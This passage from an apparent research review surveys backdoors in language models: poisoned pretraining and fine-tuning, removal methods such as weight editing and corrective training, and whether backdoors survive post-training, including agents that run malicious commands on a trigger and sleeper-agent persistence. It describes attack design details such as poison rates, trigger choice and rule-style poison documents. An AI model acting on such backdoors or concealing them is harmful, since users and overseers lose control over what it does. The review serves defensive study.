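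Kim and colleagues removed this backdoor completely with their method, NEEDLE, which edits the weights without further training. They ran 100 prompts through the model with and without the trigger and averaged the difference in its internal activity to get a direction associated with the backdoor. They then changed the weights in the middle and later layers so that they no longer add to the model's internal activity along that direction, while protecting four directions linked to refusing harmful requests. Across all six backdoors, the mean attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma and from 99.1% to 5% in Qwen.

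The comparison with fine-tuning isn't quite fair for the secret key, because NEEDLE used coding prompts and the correcting examples did not. A hundred coding requests containing the trigger, paired with normal code, might have worked as well. The correcting examples were more effective on the refusal backdoor, where NEEDLE left attack success rates of up to 15.5%.

#### The cost to normal ability

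Fine-tuning on correcting examples did not lower the models' average score on five general benchmarks. In the models with the secret-key backdoor, scores on math word problems fell by about 4 to 8 points, but they fell by similar amounts when the prompts did not contain the trigger, so ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca seems to cause the loss.

Safety declined more. After training on correcting examples for the refusal backdoor, the share of harmful test prompts that the models gave harmful answers to rose by 12 to 19 percentage points, but by only 2 to 8 points when the prompts lacked the trigger. The correcting examples train the model to answer when the backdoor would make it refuse, and some of that apparently carries over to requests it should refuse.

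### Why the gap with ordinary text is so large

Pythia allows a rough comparison of doses. The backdoor planted near the end of pretraining still worked part of the time after about a million clean sequences, or 2.1 billion tokens. In the alignment test, 2,000 German questions in 250 steps nearly removed a language switch from the same base model, at a similar learning rate. That is about 500 times fewer examples. If each question and answer took 200 tokens, the whole set would be 400,000 tokens, less than a five-thousandth of the ordinary text. (The training methods differed, and the backdoors may not have been equally strong.)

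Much of the gap comes from how a model learns from its errors. Treat the start of an answer as a choice between German and English, and let p be the probability the model gives to German. If the training example continues in English, the loss is −ln(1 − p). The log-odds of German are ln(p / (1 − p)), and differentiating the loss with respect to them gives

downward push on the log-odds of German = p

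If the model gives German a probability of 99% on a correcting example, training on that example pushes the model away from German with a strength of 0.99. On an ordinary English text without the trigger, the probability of German might be 0.01%, so the push is only 0.0001. Matching one correcting example would take about 9,900 such texts, even if their effect carried over fully to triggered prompts. In practice only part of the effect carries over, and Clarke and colleagues found that contrasting clean data can even tie the payload more closely to the trigger.

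A German question is a useful compromise. The model is likely to answer it in German, so training on an English answer produces a large weight update, although the question has less in common with the backdoor than a triggered prompt does.

For the same reason, payload-opposing examples work only if the model is inclined to produce the payload on them. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning of Llama, half of the harmful requests had no trigger and ended in a refusal, yet the backdoor formed. The model already refused those requests, so it had little to learn from them. Likewise, training on normal answers to prompts without the trigger barely weakened Kim and colleagues' refusal backdoor, because the model already answered those prompts normally.

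### When the defender doesn't know the trigger

However, the defender usually knows neither the trigger nor the payload, because an attacker can choose any string as a trigger and any of countless behaviors as a payload, and has no reason to reveal either.

Knowing the trigger makes a backdoor much easier to weaken. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activity. A vector built from six general questions worked no better than random vectors. One built from the trigger worked better, but the researchers note that a user wouldn't know the trigger.

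#### Reconstructing the trigger

Some recent methods try to recover the trigger from the poisoned model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) does this by comparing the fine-tuned weights with a clean reference model. Editing the first six layers to remove the direction belonging to the most suspicious token lowered the mean attack success rate (ASR) across 17 backdoored models from 100% to 14%. Clean accuracy dropped from 87% to 82%. One pass of ordinary fine-tuning on the defender's own clean data left the ASR at 99%.

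The results behind this average were uneven. Fourteen of the 17 models passed the researchers' test, which required an attack success rate (ASR) below 10% and little loss of ability. If the ASRs of those fourteen were all close to zero, the other three would have averaged about 80%. Removing the three most suspicious tokens instead of one gave worse results, with an ASR of 30% and a clean accuracy of 61%. Even removing a random token lowered the ASR to 65%, so a moderate fall does not prove that the defender has found the trigger.

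Corrective training also works with a trigger the defender has recovered. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. After their detector identified the trigger, the researchers trained each model on 512 clean prompts for 600 steps, using the model's own outputs as the target, so they needed no written answers. The mean attack success rate (ASR) fell from 95% to 1%.

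The paper also considers an attacker who tries to hide the trigger by penalizing any change it makes to the model's first predictions. The penalty made the attack itself much less successful. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one way of hiding the trigger.

A defender may not need the exact string, only its effect inside the network. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, do this for image classifiers. For each class k, they find the smallest shift s that, when added to the network's final internal representation of every clean image, makes the network choose k:

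minimize ½‖s‖², subject to (wₖ − wⱼ) · (s + xᵢ) ≥ 0

Here xᵢ is the representation of image i, the w's are the classes' output weights, and the condition must hold for every image and every other class j. A backdoor makes its target class unusually easy to reach, so an exceptionally small shift reveals the backdoor. The researchers then train the network to classify images correctly even with that shift added.

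A defender needs some idea of which outputs to look for in a language model, because the model can produce any text, whereas a classifier has a fixed list of classes to check.

#### Training against broad kinds of bad output

A defender can try to guess the general type of payload. Kim and colleagues describe BEEAR, a 2024 defense that finds internal changes that make a model give unwanted responses, then trains the model to respond safely despite them. The defender must define "unwanted" but doesn't need to know the trigger. One fake key inserted into otherwise normal code could easily fall outside that definition.

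Harmful compliance is an easier payload to define, and it worries the researchers. Vasilios Mavroudis, a member of Souly's team, told Fortune (2025) that a model might drop its safety training when it detects a specific sequence of words. Developers have plenty of refusals to train on, but a model that already refuses reliably without the trigger will learn little from more of them. Developers therefore have to find prompts or internal changes that bring out the bad behavior first.

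Methods that don't rely on assumptions about the backdoor have been less dependable. Kim and colleagues tested one called CROW, which fine-tunes a model on 100 clean examples and penalizes abrupt changes between neighboring layers. In Gemma, it reduced the mean ASR to 5%, but it also lowered the model's general performance by 15% and raised the rate of harmful answers by 20 points. In Qwen, the ASR was still 63%.

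Huang and colleagues tested whether a defender who doesn't know the original trigger could remove the original backdoor by adding a second one, then training the second one away with correcting examples. Adding the second backdoor had by itself erased just over half of the originals. After the correcting stage, the original backdoor's attack success rate was below 5% in 35 of 40 runs, although these runs leaned toward backdoors that had already weakened. It is hard to judge how much the second backdoor contributed without a comparison that uses the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning.

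Finding one trigger may help remove others planted by the same attacker. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four backdoors together and trained one away, the remaining backdoors had an attack success rate below 5% in 52 of 60 measurements. Removing a backdoor triggered by a range of internet addresses weakened the others least.

#### Triggers that occur in ordinary text

If the trigger sometimes appears in clean data, that data contains correcting examples by accident. Suppose a phrase occurs in one of every million Pythia sequences. The second half of pretraining covers about 74 million sequences, so the model would see about 74 correcting examples, close to the number that mattered in fine-tuning.

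They would be much weaker there, because each would share its step with 1,023 other sequences and nearly 1,000 steps would pass before the next one. An attacker can also avoid accidental corrections by choosing a string that nobody else writes, such as the three Latin-sounding words. Common triggers are riskier for the attacker, but it would be unwise to count on accidental corrections.

### Erased or only hidden

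A low attack success rate (ASR) shows that the model rarely produces the payload, but the model may still retain some of what it learned from the poisoned data. When the model trains on a correcting example, the gradient on the payload's logit equals the payload's probability, so it shrinks as the payload becomes less likely. At a probability of 1%, the gradient is about a hundredth of what it was when the payload was nearly certain.

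As an invented example, suppose an unpoisoned model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of switching to German after the trigger. Poisoning raises this to 99%, and correcting examples lower it to 1%. The model still has 43% of the original gain in log-odds, even though an ASR of 1% looks like success. Facts inserted into models left similar traces after the models stopped answering correctly.

Huang and colleagues found more direct signs that a model can still recognize a trigger after it stops acting on it. Their poisoned models announced the trigger in words before carrying out the malicious action. In one form of corrective training, they taught models to announce the trigger, decline the action and continue with the user's task. Three models they checked after this training still announced the trigger every time but no longer carried out the malicious action.

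They also looked inside a model that had transferred money when the user connected from certain internet addresses. They had trained it on a second backdoor, removed that one, and restored normal behavior on the original trigger. Using a tool that translates internal activity into the words it promotes, they still found traces of the old trigger in intermediate layers. This is a single illustrated case, and such traces may not be enough to revive the behavior.

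A model that stops performing a backdoor's action but still recognizes its trigger could be dangerous, because it may attach a new action to that trigger. In 19 experiments, a second backdoor stopped the first one's action, but the model kept recognizing the old trigger. In eight of these, the old trigger then set off the new malicious action at least half the time.

NEEDLE may erase more of a backdoor than fine-tuning does. After the edit, Gemma's internal activity in the deepest layers was nearly the same whether or not a prompt contained the refusal backdoor's trigger. However, the method does not change the first 11 layers, so those layers could still detect the trigger.

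A relearning test would help show whether a repair erased the backdoor or only suppressed it. Researchers would train a repaired model and a never-poisoned one on the same few poisoned examples and compare how quickly their ASRs rise. If the repaired model learned the backdoor much faster, the repair had left behind something that helps relearning. Researchers could also fine-tune the repaired model on unrelated clean data and check whether the payload returns without new poison. Souly and colleagues report neither test for their German questions, and Kim and colleagues leave both to future work.

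## Whether pretrained backdoors survive post-training

Developers have to suspect a backdoor before they can write training examples to remove it. Most developers post-train a model only to make it helpful and safe, so any effect on a backdoor is accidental. In the experiments so far, clean post-training erased some behaviors that models learned from poisoned pretraining data, but others still worked in the finished assistant.

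### Four behaviors in a chatbot

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether poison from pretraining persists in a finished chatbot. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens and appeared at random positions.

Each model learned one of four behaviors. Three were backdoors, in which a trigger made the model either write gibberish, repeat the prompt (which could leak confidential instructions) or comply with harmful requests. The fourth was a general bias that needed no trigger, such as favoring one brand of printer or wrongly stating which of two mountains is taller.

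The team then post-trained the models on clean data in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on helpful conversations and safe responses. The second was direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one.

Three of the four behaviors survived both stages, though the researchers used a fairly lenient standard, counting a behavior as persistent if it differed measurably from that of an unpoisoned model. The gibberish backdoor was the strongest. It worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and without the trigger the poisoned models wrote as normally as unpoisoned ones. Models with more than 1 billion parameters leaked more of their prompts after the trigger than unpoisoned models did under a handwritten attack. The biased models favored the attacker's choice more often than unpoisoned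 models did, but the researchers measured this by comparing the probabilities of two prepared answers rather than examining text the models generated.

Compliance with harmful requests did not survive post-training. With the trigger, poisoned models did not consistently give a larger share of unsafe answers than unpoisoned ones. The trigger still had some effect, since it often made the poisoned models' answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models with so little pretraining may be unable to answer a harmful request coherently.

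Another possible explanation is the safety data. A base model continues harmful conversations even without the trigger, so the safe answers may have served as examples that oppose the payload. The post-training data could not correct the gibberish in the same way, because the poisoned models wrote normally on ordinary prompts.

The team also lowered the share of poison for the gibberish backdoor. The backdoor worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it still clearly survived post-training at 0.001%. That lowest share is about a million tokens, a little more than twice as many as in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used.

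Judging by the number of checkpoints it planned to release, the team did only one training run for each combination of behavior, poison rate and model size, so chance may have affected individual results. Bordt and Pawelczyk replicated part of this work by planting two backdoors in their long training run, but they did not test the backdoors after safety training.

### Sleeper agents

Interest in persistence had grown earlier in 2024 with *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues. According to Huang and colleagues' summary of the paper, some backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to bring out the bad behavior. Adversarial training may have made the models better at recognizing their triggers. Souly and colleagues add that the backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models.

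As Zhang and colleagues point out, Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors by fine-tuning finished models on a large amount of malicious data, not during pretraining. Their results therefore show that safety training can fail to remove an existing backdoor, but not that poisoned web pages could create one.

### A malicious command in a command-line agent

Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous payload in models with more post-training. They built agents that carry out a user's requests by writing terminal commands, and the payload was a malicious command. They trained models with the Qwen3 architecture from scratch at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison.

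Clean post-training had three stages: supervised fine-tuning on terminal tasks and general conversations, DPO on safety preferences, and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks that a program could check. The team then gave each agent about 1,000 triggered prompts and sampled 32 responses to each prompt.

One trigger was a type of file path that could appear in an ordinary user request. When prompts contained this trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the payload in at least one response to 92.0% of them after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. About half of all responses to prompts with the trigger contained the payload. The backdoor worked equally well on paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents, so the model had learned a general pattern.

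Attack success could not be measured well before post-training. The base model produced the payload on 30% of prompts on average, but the three runs ranged from 1% to 85%. Hu and colleagues explain that the base model had not yet learned the chat format in which the agent receives requests. The rise to 92% after post-training therefore shows that the backdoor became usable. Fine-tuning may also have weakened the association the model had learned, but the two effects would occur together, so the success rate cannot separate them.

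The three stages also differed greatly in how much training they applied. The published settings imply about 11,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning at a peak learning rate of 0.00004, and about 220 steps of DPO at a peak of 0.000001. Summed over all steps, the learning rate for DPO was about 1/2,000 of that for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning used 200 tasks in about 60 batches. Most of the evidence for persistence therefore comes from supervised fine-tuning, and heavier preference training might have had more effect.

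### Larger models and rarer triggers

The table gives the results after all three stages. The ranges cover three training runs with different random seeds.

| Model size | File path: at least 1 of 32 responses | File path: single responses | Rare string: at least 1 of 32 responses | Rare string: single responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0–3.6%) | 0.1% |
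| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |

Average success rose with model size for both triggers, although some of the ranges overlap. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models better retain a rare association through post-training. Larger models may also have learned the association more strongly during pretraining, as they do with inserted facts. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could measure the log probability of the payload in the format of the poisoned documents before and after each post-training stage.

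Other studies don't show a consistent effect of size. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to the prompt-repeating backdoor, but saw no clear pattern for the other behaviors.

The second trigger, a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it, was much less effective. It produced the payload in 1.8% of responses, concentrated in a small set of prompts. If every response had the same independent 1.8% chance of containing the payload, about 44% of prompts would produce it at least once in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did. On those prompts, the payload appeared in about one response in six.

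The test prompts may explain part of the gap between the triggers. The file paths appeared in requests for help setting up software, where a command like the payload fits fairly naturally. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, such as managing files, and the team had rejected tasks that involved downloading or installing anything. A fair comparison would put both triggers into the same requests.

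The experiment also has better controls for the rare string than for the file path. On the same tasks without the string, the poisoned agents produced the payload in at most 0.06% of responses, and agents without poisoned pretraining never produced it on any prompt. Hu and colleagues don't report a matching test of the setup requests without the file path, so the payload may be triggered partly by the path and partly by the type of request.

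### How much poison was needed

At 0.1%, the poison came to roughly 500,000 short documents, 2,000 times the number in the 250-document result. The team tested smaller amounts with the rare string in the 4-billion-parameter model, with one run per amount.

| Poisoned documents | Prompts with the payload in at least 1 of 32 responses | Single responses |
|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
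| 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

With 2,500 poisoned documents, the trigger still produced the backdoor behavior on about 14 of 1,000 prompts after post-training. The behavior never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor did survive, but it rarely worked. The rate was slightly lower with 50,000 documents, which Hu and colleagues attribute to variation between runs.

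That variation can be large. In another single run, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with 50,000 poisoned documents had a rate of 20.8% after all three stages. This smaller model had trained on 40 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, so poison made up a larger share of its data, but a 25-fold difference is also a reason not to read much into any one run.

With 250 documents, the payload never appeared after post-training in any of the five runs. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues, whose 250 documents produced gibberish in base models that had no post-training. Their documents were also about eight times as long, so their 250 are closer in total tokens to the 2,500 used here than to the 250.

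### Documents that state a rule

Hu and colleagues compared two styles of poisoned document. One states in ordinary prose that the trigger is associated with the payload. The other shows a sample conversation in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant responds with the payload.

After post-training, the 4-billion-parameter agents trained on stated rules produced the payload on 92.7% of the file-path prompts, compared with 3.2% for the agents trained on demonstrations. On prompts with the rare string, the rates were 10.5% and 0.0%.

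The team offer "one possible explanation" for the difference between demonstrations and stated rules. A demonstration trains the model to give a particular response in a conversation, and clean post-training consists largely of conversations with other responses, which may overwrite it. A stated rule gives the model something closer to a belief about what to do in a situation. Clean data on how to use a terminal doesn't contradict that belief, so the agent can still act on it, even in a chat format that wasn't in the poisoned data.

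This account is plausible but untested, and "outlasted" may be the wrong word. The demonstrations had almost no effect on the base models in the team's tests either. Those tests used the agent's chat format, so it's unclear from them whether the models had learned the demonstrated response and then lost it or had never learned it well. The stated rules also came in more types of document than the demonstrations (50 versus 20), and the greater variety could have helped the model generalize.

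Zhang and colleagues' results are evidence against a general rule that behaviors taught by demonstration don't last. All of their poisoned documents were sample conversations, yet three of the four behaviors survived post-training. Demonstrations may be enough to make a simple behavior last, such as producing gibberish or copying the prompt.

A fair test would match the two styles for variety and length, then prompt the base model in the same format as the demonstrations. If the model produces the payload in that format before post-training but not after, post-training overwrote the response. To test whether the agent acts on a belief, researchers could ask it after post-training what it should do when it sees the trigger, then train it on plain statements that the rule is false. If it does act on a belief, those statements should sharply reduce attack success, even though they contain no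 examples of the agent responding normally.

### Further fine-tuning by users

Users may train a released model several more times to adapt it. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, studied this with three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that made the models refuse to answer. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of the original task, which was to judge whether film reviews were positive, and afterwards on mathematics and programming.

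Backdoors that weren't optimized to last usually faded. After the first round of training on clean data, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 70% in the smallest model, from 87% to 4% in the second, and from 46% to zero in the third. Backdoors optimized to last kept a success rate of 99% or 100% through both rounds.

Even an optimized backdoor could weaken. In one model, its success rate dropped to 67% when the second round of training included no data from the original task, but stayed at 100% when the researchers mixed that data back in. Developers mix in old data to preserve a model's earlier skills, and doing so can also preserve a backdoor.

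The optimized results probably overstate the threat from poisoned web pages, because the researchers had full access to the model when they planted the backdoor. Someone who posts documents online doesn't know the model or its training recipe.

Zhan and colleagues used fine-tuning to plant a malicious command in coding agents as a plain backdoor. They then trained the agents on clean programming tasks, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. The backdoor weakened mostly during supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning barely changed what was left.

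| Model size | Before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so a one-point change means one prompt had a different result. The 30-billion-parameter model uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, which makes it a poor test of whether backdoors last longer in larger models.

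Reinforcement learning adjusts a model based on the responses it produces. In the team's tests, these agents never produced the payload without the trigger. If the trigger is also absent from the training tasks, the payload never appears, so the reward can't discourage it. Zhan and colleagues don't test this explanation.

### Why some backdoors were easier to remove

These results seem to conflict with other cases in which backdoors were easy to remove. Ordinary fine-tuning nearly eliminated the Llama backdoor, and a few targeted examples weakened the language-switching backdoors. The table compares cases in which the later training was not meant to remove a known backdoor.

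| Study | Payload | How the model learned it | Later clean training | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish | Pretraining, 0.1% poison | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO | Up to 100% of prompts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Harmful compliance | Pretraining, 0.1% poison | The same, with safe answers to harmful requests | No consistent increase |
| Hu and colleagues, 4B, file path | Malicious command | Pretraining, about 500,000 documents | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning | 51% of responses |
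| Hu and colleagues, 4B, rare string | Malicious command | Pretraining, about 500,000 documents | The same | 2% of responses |
| Zhan and colleagues, 7B | Malicious command | Fine-tuning, 2,345 triggered examples | Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | 20% of responses |
| Souly and colleagues, Llama | Harmful compliance | Fine-tuning, 20 to 1,000 examples | Ordinary instructions | Near zero |

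Part of the conflict comes from how researchers count successes. For their headline figure, Hu and colleagues allowed 32 tries per prompt, while most other studies allow one. With one try per prompt, their rare-string backdoor worked less often after post-training than any of the three that Zhan and colleagues planted by fine-tuning, so learning a backdoor in pretraining doesn't by itself make it more durable.

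Whether a backdoor survives depends heavily on the behavior it triggers. Harmful compliance, which developers routinely train against, disappeared in both cases in the table. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), about 90 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to create a backdoor that switched off refusals, and clean DPO on a harmlessness dataset then deactivated it. DPO did not deactivate Hu and colleagues' malicious-command backdoor. Their safety preference data had little to do with terminal commands, and their DPO stage was also very light.

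Later training can also interfere with the trigger. When Huang and colleagues trained a second backdoor into a model that already had one, the original never survived intact if both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names or two languages. Clean post-training text that happens to resemble a trigger might have a similar, weaker effect, but these experiments didn't test that because their second round of training used poisoned data.

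One likely reason the file-path backdoor survived and Llama's vanished is that Hu and colleagues' models had trained on at least 500 times as many poisoned documents. The amount of clean training does not explain the difference, since the learning rates in their supervised fine-tuning add up to about 0.22, compared with 0.16 in the Llama test, and their batches were twice as large. Llama's backdoor also had to overcome refusals the model had learned earlier, while nothing in the agent's history opposed the malicious command after the trigger.

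Model size cannot explain that contrast either, because the Llama model has 8 billion parameters, twice as many as the largest agent. Size may still matter when everything else is equal, as in Hu and colleagues' comparison. No study has yet compared the same backdoor planted in one copy of a model during pretraining and in another copy during fine-tuning, with both backdoors equally strong at first and both copies given the same post-training.
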